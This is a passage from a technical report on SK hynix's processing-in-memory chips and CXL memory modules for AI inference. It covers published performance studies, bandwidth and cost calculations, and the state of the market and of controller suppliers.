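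Part of the loss comes from memory allocation. AiM has no instructions for loops or for looking up addresses, so software must prepare commands with fixed addresses and reserve room for the longest allowed conversation. In one test set the average prompt was about 14,000 tokens, which would leave more than half of a 32,000-token reservation empty. The system can then process fewer requests together. The usual placement also keeps each attention head's cache within one memory channel, so some channels are idle while others are overloaded. Finally, moving data in and out of the chips' small buffers took more than half the time in both attention steps.

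Koo and colleagues proposed a fix for each problem: allocating memory as conversations grow, spreading each conversation's tokens over all the channels of a module, and adding a second set of buffers so that transfers can overlap with arithmetic. Together, these changes raised utilization to about 30% and throughput by 2 to 2.4 times. The extra buffers would enlarge the chip by only about 0.4%.

The unmodified design did badly at scale. With 1,024 GB of memory, it ran a 7-billion-parameter model about a quarter slower than a hypothetical GPU system with ordinary GDDR6 of the same external bandwidth. The Qwen1.5 models tested do not share key-value heads; many newer models do, which would add the overhead of repeated reading. The study also casts some doubt on attention offloading, since systems built entirely from the improved AiM modules outperformed those that allocated half the memory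 to GPUs.

### CENT, a system without GPUs

CENT, a system that Gu and colleagues simulated in 2025, takes this idea further by removing the GPUs. It uses a CXL switch to connect 32 devices, each with 16 GB of AiM-style memory, the same capacity as the first AiMX card. A controller on each device handles softmax and other functions.

CENT handles batching by pipelining. It spreads the model's layers over the devices, and each layer works on a different request, so Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, has 80 requests in progress at once. The chips still read the weights again for every request, but they have enough internal bandwidth to do this, 512 TB/s in total compared with 8 TB/s for the four A100s used as the baseline.

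Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2, CENT had 2.3 times the throughput of A100s at similar power, used 2.9 times less energy per token and produced 5.2 times as many tokens per dollar. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the only one of the three with shared key-value heads, CENT had only 1.2 times the throughput, despite having 64 times the bandwidth. Gu and colleagues put the hourly cost at $0.73 for CENT and $1.76 for the GPUs, so CENT still produced almost three times as many tokens per dollar on this model. Its throughput advantage rose to 3.3 times with contexts of 32,000 tokens, but this assumes memory chips with twice the capacity.

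The cost advantage is therefore more important than the speed, but it depends on several assumptions. Gu and colleagues priced an A100 at $10,000, half the lowest price they found, which favours the GPUs. Their estimate of about $12 per CXL controller favours AiM, because it spreads the design cost over 3 million units, a volume that no AiM product has come near. The test also used short prompts of 512 tokens and long answers of 3,584. Prefill took only 2% of the GPUs' time, so it hardly mattered that the GPUs were 2.5 times faster at it. A service that summarizes long documents would have long prompts and short answers, and Gu and colleagues suggest leaving prefill to GPUs in such cases.

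The CENT paper also compares the system with AttAcc, an academic design that gives GPUs HBM that can compute and, like SK hynix's 2024 system, offloads attention to memory. CENT had between 0.5 and 1.1 times AttAcc's throughput on GPT-3 but produced 1.8 to 3.7 times as many tokens per dollar. If these estimates are right, AiM's main benefit is that it could replace expensive GPUs, and SK hynix's demonstrations lose much of that benefit because they still use an H100 for every two cards.

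### Servers, racks and no named customer

SK hynix showed AiM chips, AiMX cards and a working server again at the AI Infra Summit in September 2026. According to 권, Lim also proposed linking many PIM devices across whole servers and racks. He argued that GPUs with HBM can no longer meet every need, because some services require very fast responses and others require long contexts at low cost. *SK Hynix looks beyond HBM as inference workloads diversify* (Wang, 2026) describes these differing needs as the basis of the company's wider memory strategy.

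AiMX looks better suited to fast responses. Its main rivals there are chips that keep the whole model in SRAM, the kind Lim used for the 300-fold capacity comparison. Patel and Singh report that Groq, the best-known maker of these chips, fits 230 MB on each and needs about 576 of them to run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at roughly 300 tokens per second for each user. Five 32 GB AiMX cards could hold the same model. If each card reached the 6 TB/s modelled for the smaller version, together they could read the model's weights about 210 times a second. That would limit a single user to a speed similar to Groq's, but with far less hardware. Nvidia reportedly paid around $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology, a sign that this market is valuable.

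That comparison depends on full-speed cards, which SK hynix has not yet shown. In 2023 Kwon and colleagues presented a layout with custom controller chips instead of FPGAs, but they labelled it "hypothetical yet feasible". The 2024 card still used FPGAs at a sixth of the rated speed. SK hynix has not named a customer for AiMX, and no company is publicly known to use it in a commercial service.

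## CXL memory modules

An AiMX card reads its memory very quickly but holds only 32 GB. SK hynix's CXL modules instead give a server far more DRAM than its memory slots can hold, but over a slower connection.

### How a processor reads memory over CXL

Ordinary memory modules sit in slots that connect directly to the processor's own memory controllers. A CXL module uses PCI Express lanes instead and has a controller of its own. The operating system treats it as a region of main memory, so programs can use it with the same load and store instructions. When a program loads data that is not already in the processor's caches, three things happen:

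1. The processor packs the request into a small fixed-size packet and sends it over the PCI Express lanes.
2. The module's controller unpacks the request and reads the DRAM.
3. The controller returns 64 bytes of data, which the processor places in its cache.

Accessing CXL memory takes about twice as long as accessing ordinary memory. *CXLAimPod* (2025) gives a latency of 130 to 200 nanoseconds for CXL and 75 to 85 for DDR5. In servers with two processors, latency also depends on which processor the module is attached to. *Next-Gen Computing Systems with Compute Express Link* (2024), a survey, cites measurements of 256 nanoseconds when the module is attached to the processor requesting the data and 485 when it is attached to the other.

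The delay makes the available bandwidth harder to use. To read 36 GB/s in 64-byte pieces, a processor needs about 113 requests in progress if the delay is 200 nanoseconds, compared with 45 if it is 80 nanoseconds. In the *CXLAimPod* tests, CXL memory needed 172 threads to reach its peak bandwidth, while DDR5 needed 64. Even then, CXL reached only 17% to 29% of DDR5's bandwidth. Part of that gap comes from the number of modules, because servers have fewer CXL slots than DDR slots, as *Architectural and System Implications of CXL-enabled Tiered Memory* (2025) points out.

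### Software that sorts the data

A server with both kinds of memory needs software to decide where data goes. SK hynix wrote the Heterogeneous Memory Software Development Kit (HMSDK) for this and integrated it into Linux in September 2024. SK hynix (2025) describes two functions.

Spreading data over DDR5 and CXL modules can increase bandwidth because the processor can read from both at the same time, but the gain depends on how the data is divided. Suppose a server has three DDR5 modules with a combined bandwidth of 115 GB/s and one CXL module with 36 GB/s. If a quarter of the data is on the CXL module, the server can read at about 144 GB/s. If half is there, the CXL module limits the total to 72 GB/s, which is less than the DDR5 modules provide on their own.

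The other function moves data according to how often programs use it, keeping frequently used data in DDR5 and the rest in CXL memory. If 90% of accesses go to DDR5 at 80 nanoseconds and 10% go to CXL at 200 nanoseconds, the average is 92 nanoseconds, only 15% slower than DDR5 alone. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Targets 2026 CXL 3.2 Mass Production* (2026), the CXL 3.2 standard adds a hardware unit that monitors how often programs use each part of memory. This should make the sorting easier.

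### CMM-DDR5, validated but with no named buyer

In April 2025, SK hynix announced that a customer had finished validating its 96 GB CMM-DDR5. It gave the module's bandwidth as 36 GB/s and claimed 50% more capacity and 30% more bandwidth "compared to previous DDR5 modules". The bandwidth claim can't refer to single modules, since an ordinary DDR5-4800 module provides 38.4 GB/s. Both percentages fit a server that adds one CXL module for every three 64 GB DDR5-4800 modules, because 96 GB is half of the three modules' combined 192 GB and 36 GB/s is 31% of their combined 115 GB/s.

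In June 2024, SK hynix claimed gains of up to 100% in capacity and 50% in bandwidth (StorageNewsletter, 2024). Those figures roughly fit a server with one CXL module for every two ordinary 48 GB modules, so the percentages depend mostly on how many of each kind the server has. The bandwidth figure also assumes that the bandwidths of the two kinds add up, but *Architectural and System Implications of CXL-enabled Tiered Memory* found that ordinary memory lost a significant share of its bandwidth when the processor was also handling CXL requests.

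A second customer was validating a 128 GB version in April 2025. SK hynix does not seem to have announced the result, but the 128 GB module has since become its standard first-generation product. At HPE Discover in June 2026, SK hynix (2026) displayed it beside a 256 GB second-generation module based on CXL 3.2. In its account of the event, the company says it supplies HPE with an SSD and a 64 GB DDR5 module, but does not mention supplying a CXL module. In July, TrendForce reported that SK hynix was talking with customers about supplying the second-generation module and had not disclosed a date for mass production. The company has not publicly named a buyer for either generation.

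### What 36 GB/s is good for

At 36 GB/s, reading the 350 GB of weights in Kwon's chatbot example takes 9.7 seconds per token. A server would need four 96 GB modules to hold the weights. Even if it read all four in parallel, each token would take 2.4 seconds, about 100 times as long as on the five GPUs in the example. The 261-token answer would take more than ten minutes instead of six seconds.

The module is much better suited to conversations that have paused. When a user stops to think, the system can move that user's KV cache from GPU memory to the module and bring it back with the next message. For Llama 3 70B, the cache of an 8,000-token conversation is 2.6 GB, which a CXL module can return in 73 milliseconds. If the system deleted the cache instead, two H100 GPUs would need almost 0.6 seconds at peak speed to process the whole conversation again. Ordinary server memory could return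 the cache at least as quickly, so CXL is useful here only once that memory is full.

### One pool for several servers

A server normally can't use another server's memory, so a job can run out of memory while the next server has hundreds of gigabytes free. Engineers call this unused memory stranded memory. Niagara, a prototype that SK hynix (2023) showed at a supercomputing conference, puts CXL memory in a separate box that several servers connect to. Each server can take more memory from this pool when it needs it and return it later. Servers can also share data in the pool instead of sending each other copies over a network. SK hynix demonstrated this with Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many machines, and showed a second version of Niagara in 2024.

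At SEMICON Taiwan in September 2026, Kim Ho-sik, who also proposed computing in HBM there, applied the idea to AI agents. Agents work through a task in many steps and accumulate long contexts. Kim estimated that 1,000 agents with 32,000 tokens each need about 10.5 TB of KV cache, roughly half of all the HBM in an Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배*. The figure matches Llama 3 70B, which needs 320 KB (327,680 bytes) per token:

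1,000 agents × 32,000 tokens × 327,680 bytes = 10.5 TB

The rack has 72 GPUs with 288 GB of HBM each, or 20.7 TB in total. The cache would take up 51% of that, leaving plenty of room for the 140 GB of weights. The rack would run out of space at a little under 2,000 such agents, or at 1,000 agents with contexts about twice as long. Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers would double those limits.

CXL memory could hold the overflow, but only for agents that are waiting, for example while a web search or a program runs. The 10.5 TB would fill 110 of the 96 GB modules. Reading a full module takes 2.7 seconds, so agents running from CXL memory would each produce one token every 2.7 seconds. The rack's HBM could supply the same data in about 7 milliseconds.

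Kim also proposed using shared memory to connect prefill and decode, which large services often run on different servers. Today the prefill server has to copy the finished KV cache, 10.5 GB for each of these agents, to the decode server. With a shared pool, the decode server could read the cache in place. Kim gave Niagara and Alibaba Cloud's Beluga as examples of such systems.

*Shared CXL memory pools come with steep software tax* (Downing, 2026) reports that a University of Texas at Arlington test of four servers sharing a CXL pool found software overhead steep enough that it could prevent such systems from growing. Some overhead is expected because each processor caches recent data. If one server changes that data, the others may keep using old copies unless hardware or software intervenes. The KV cache should be one of the easier cases because its entries don't change once written, but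 the servers still have to agree on which entries exist and when to delete them.

### CMM-Ax, a module with processor cores

The CMM-Ax developed from SK hynix's Computational Memory Solution (CMS), which the company worked on with Los Alamos National Laboratory to speed up physics simulations. SK hynix renamed the second version, CMS 2.0, to CMM-Ax in October 2024 (TechPowerUp, 2024).

SK hynix built the CMM-Ax with the chip designer Marvell, whose Structera A controller contains 16 Arm Neoverse V2 cores, the kind of general-purpose core found in server processors. According to Marvell, the card has four channels of DDR5 with a total bandwidth of 200 GB/s and a planned capacity of 512 GB. Its PCI Express link carries about 63 GB/s in each direction, so the cores can read the memory about three times as fast as the host can. This advantage is smaller than the sixteenfold one inside a GDDR6-AiM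 chip.

The card's cores can run almost any program. The host writes a command into memory that it shares with the card, and software on the card divides the work among the cores, which read the data where it is. This avoids most of the overhead of setting up a transfer. For language models, SK hynix provides a function that computes attention. The cores also have caches, so they can fetch a key once and compare it with all the query heads that share it, which AiM cannot do.

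Marvell and SK hynix tested the card in a system called NELSSA, which combines it with GPUs. They ran a version of Llama 3 8B with contexts from 128,000 to about a million tokens, and compared NELSSA's decode speed with that of one GPU, two GPUs, and a GPU that offloads work to the host processor. The prototype card, which had only 32 GB of memory, matched the GPUs on workloads they could run. The larger gains, up to 5.5 times the throughput of one GPU and 3.6 times that of two, are projections for a card with 512 GB.

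The main workloads were eight conversations of 128,000 tokens each and one conversation of a million tokens. Each workload needs about 137 GB of cache, because this model stores 128 KB per token. At 200 GB/s, reading all of it would take 0.7 seconds for every token. NELSSA avoids this with a "4% selection ratio", which appears to mean that it uses only the most relevant 4% of earlier tokens. That would reduce the reading to 5.5 GB, which takes 27 milliseconds, plus the time to find the relevant tokens. The companies checked accuracy with RULER, a test of long-context ability, but Marvell's account doesn't include the scores. It also doesn't specify whether the GPU baselines could skip tokens in the same way. If they couldn't, some of the projected gain comes from the selection method rather than the card.

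### CXL Hybrid Memory, flash behind a DRAM cache

SK hynix's CXL Hybrid Memory combines DRAM with flash storage, which is slower but much cheaper per gigabyte. It appears to the processor as several terabytes of memory. Most of the data is on SSDs, while a smaller amount of DRAM holds the data the processor is using or will soon need. The product is presumably the "CMM hybrid" that SK hynix mentioned on its October earnings call.

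*ITME*, a 2026 paper by Jang, Min and colleagues, all from SK hynix, describes a prototype with 32 GB of DRAM in front of two SSDs. If the requested data is not in the DRAM, the controller has to fetch it from an SSD, which takes far longer. But much of a language model's data access is predictable. The model uses its weights in the same order every time, and resuming a conversation requires its old KV cache from the beginning. Software can therefore tell the device to move data into DRAM in advance. The KV caches of active conversations stay in GPU or host memory, because any delay there would stop the GPU.

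The table compares how long each kind of memory takes to read the 10.5 GB cache of one of Kim's agents. The CMM-Ax figure is for reads by its own cores, and the hybrid prototype figure assumes that prefetching keeps its DRAM supplied with data.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read 10.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| HBM on one Rubin GPU | 22 TB/s | 0.5 ms |
| CMM-Ax | 200 GB/s | 52 ms |
| CMM-DDR5, 96 GB | 36 GB/s | 0.29 s |
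| CXL Hybrid Memory prototype | 18 GB/s | 0.58 s |

Jang and colleagues report up to 35.7% more throughput than a system that offloads data only to the host's own memory, and 1.8 times the throughput of one that uses SSDs over a network. They measured these gains on a stand-in rather than the prototype. The stand-in used a standard SK hynix CXL module and two SSDs, with software doing the controller's work, and reached 22 GB/s. TrendForce repeats the 35.7% figure without mentioning the stand-in. The test is reasonable evidence that the extra capacity helps, but the finished device still has to match the stand-in's speed.

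Prefetching also has limits when the weights are in hybrid memory. The test's GPU, an A100, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To stay busy while weights arrive at 22 GB/s, it would have to apply each weight to about 14,000 tokens. A batch of long prompts in the prefill stage can provide that many tokens, but decoding the test's 128 conversations provides only 128 at a time. The weights should therefore stay in faster memory if there is room.

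SK hynix is developing CXL Hybrid Memory with XCENA, a South Korean company that designs controller chips. The two companies showed a version built on XCENA's MX1 chip at the OCP Global Summit in October 2026 (Nam, 2026, *XCENA showcases CXL memory solution for SK hynix at OCP Global Summit*). XCENA also used the MX1 to let several inference servers share a KV cache in a CXL pool, and to search stored data for material relevant to a user's question without sending all the data to the processor. Nam gives no performance figures for these demonstrations. The companies are now testing the hybrid memory with real AI inference.

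### Late processors and a small market

In April 2025, KED Global's *SK Hynix makes strides in CXL technology, escalating rivalry* (2025) cited a forecast by the research firm Yole that the CXL market would grow from $14 million in 2023 to $16 billion by 2028. Even that would be only about a fifth of SK hynix's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. By December 2025, some observers expected full commercial use only after 2027, because operating systems, AI frameworks and accelerators all had to support CXL first, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Is CXL the Next After HBM?*

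Hardware delays have added to the problem. In July, Joo (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics Delays Mass Production of CXL 3.1 Memory Modules* that Samsung had postponed mass production of its CXL 3.1 module because Intel and AMD were late with the server processors it needs. Samsung is still making its CXL 2.0 module. SK hynix's 256 GB module probably needs the same processors to reach full speed.

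Wang (2026) reports in *CXL adds memory capacity, but HBM retains its bandwidth edge* that engineers from OpenAI and Intel have also warned that CXL can't replace HBM where bandwidth is critical. They are right, but SK hynix does not propose using CXL that way. The better argument for CXL is that the KV cache is growing faster than anyone can afford to add HBM. TrendForce lists some signs of support for CXL, including plans by Nvidia, Intel and AMD to build it into their next chips and a pilot cloud service with CXL memory that Microsoft reportedly started in late 2025.

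The DRAM shortage could help or hurt demand for CXL products. It gives data centres a reason to use their existing memory more fully, which favours pooling. But making CXL modules, like making AiM chips, would take production capacity from DRAM that already has buyers. CXL Hybrid Memory is less affected because most of its capacity is flash.

### Controllers from other companies

*기존 D램 갉아먹을라"…메모리 3사, CXL 자체 컨트롤러 개발 않기로* (전, 2026) reported in July 2026 that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had scaled back or cancelled plans to sell CXL controllers of their own design. SK hynix had told its main partners that it was stopping this work, and was moving the engineers to processing-in-memory. Micron had adopted a controller from Primemas, and Samsung was keeping its own for research. *As the Big Three Memory Makers Pull Back from In-House Development* (Global Semi Research, 2026) noted that none of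 the three had formally announced the change.

전 attributes the decision mainly to a disagreement with customers over the product. The memory makers had wanted to sell complete modules, with their own controller and DRAM on one board, at a high price. Large data-centre operators preferred to put a separate controller in the server and connect cheap standard memory modules to it. If SK hynix pushed its complete modules, it would be spending heavily on a product that competed with its much larger standard memory business.

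The industry sources in 전's report do not see this as a retreat from CXL, and SK hynix's products support that view. The CMM-Ax already uses a Marvell controller, and the version of CXL Hybrid Memory shown in October uses one from XCENA. The main outside suppliers of memory expansion controllers include Astera Labs and the Chinese company Montage. In August, Montage began pilot production of what it calls the first CXL 3.2 memory expansion controller, with support from both Samsung and SK hynix (Li, 2026, *Montage brings CXL 3.2 memory expansion to AI data centres*). If customers choose separate controllers, SK hynix can still sell the DRAM, but its CXL products would then differ less from its rivals'.
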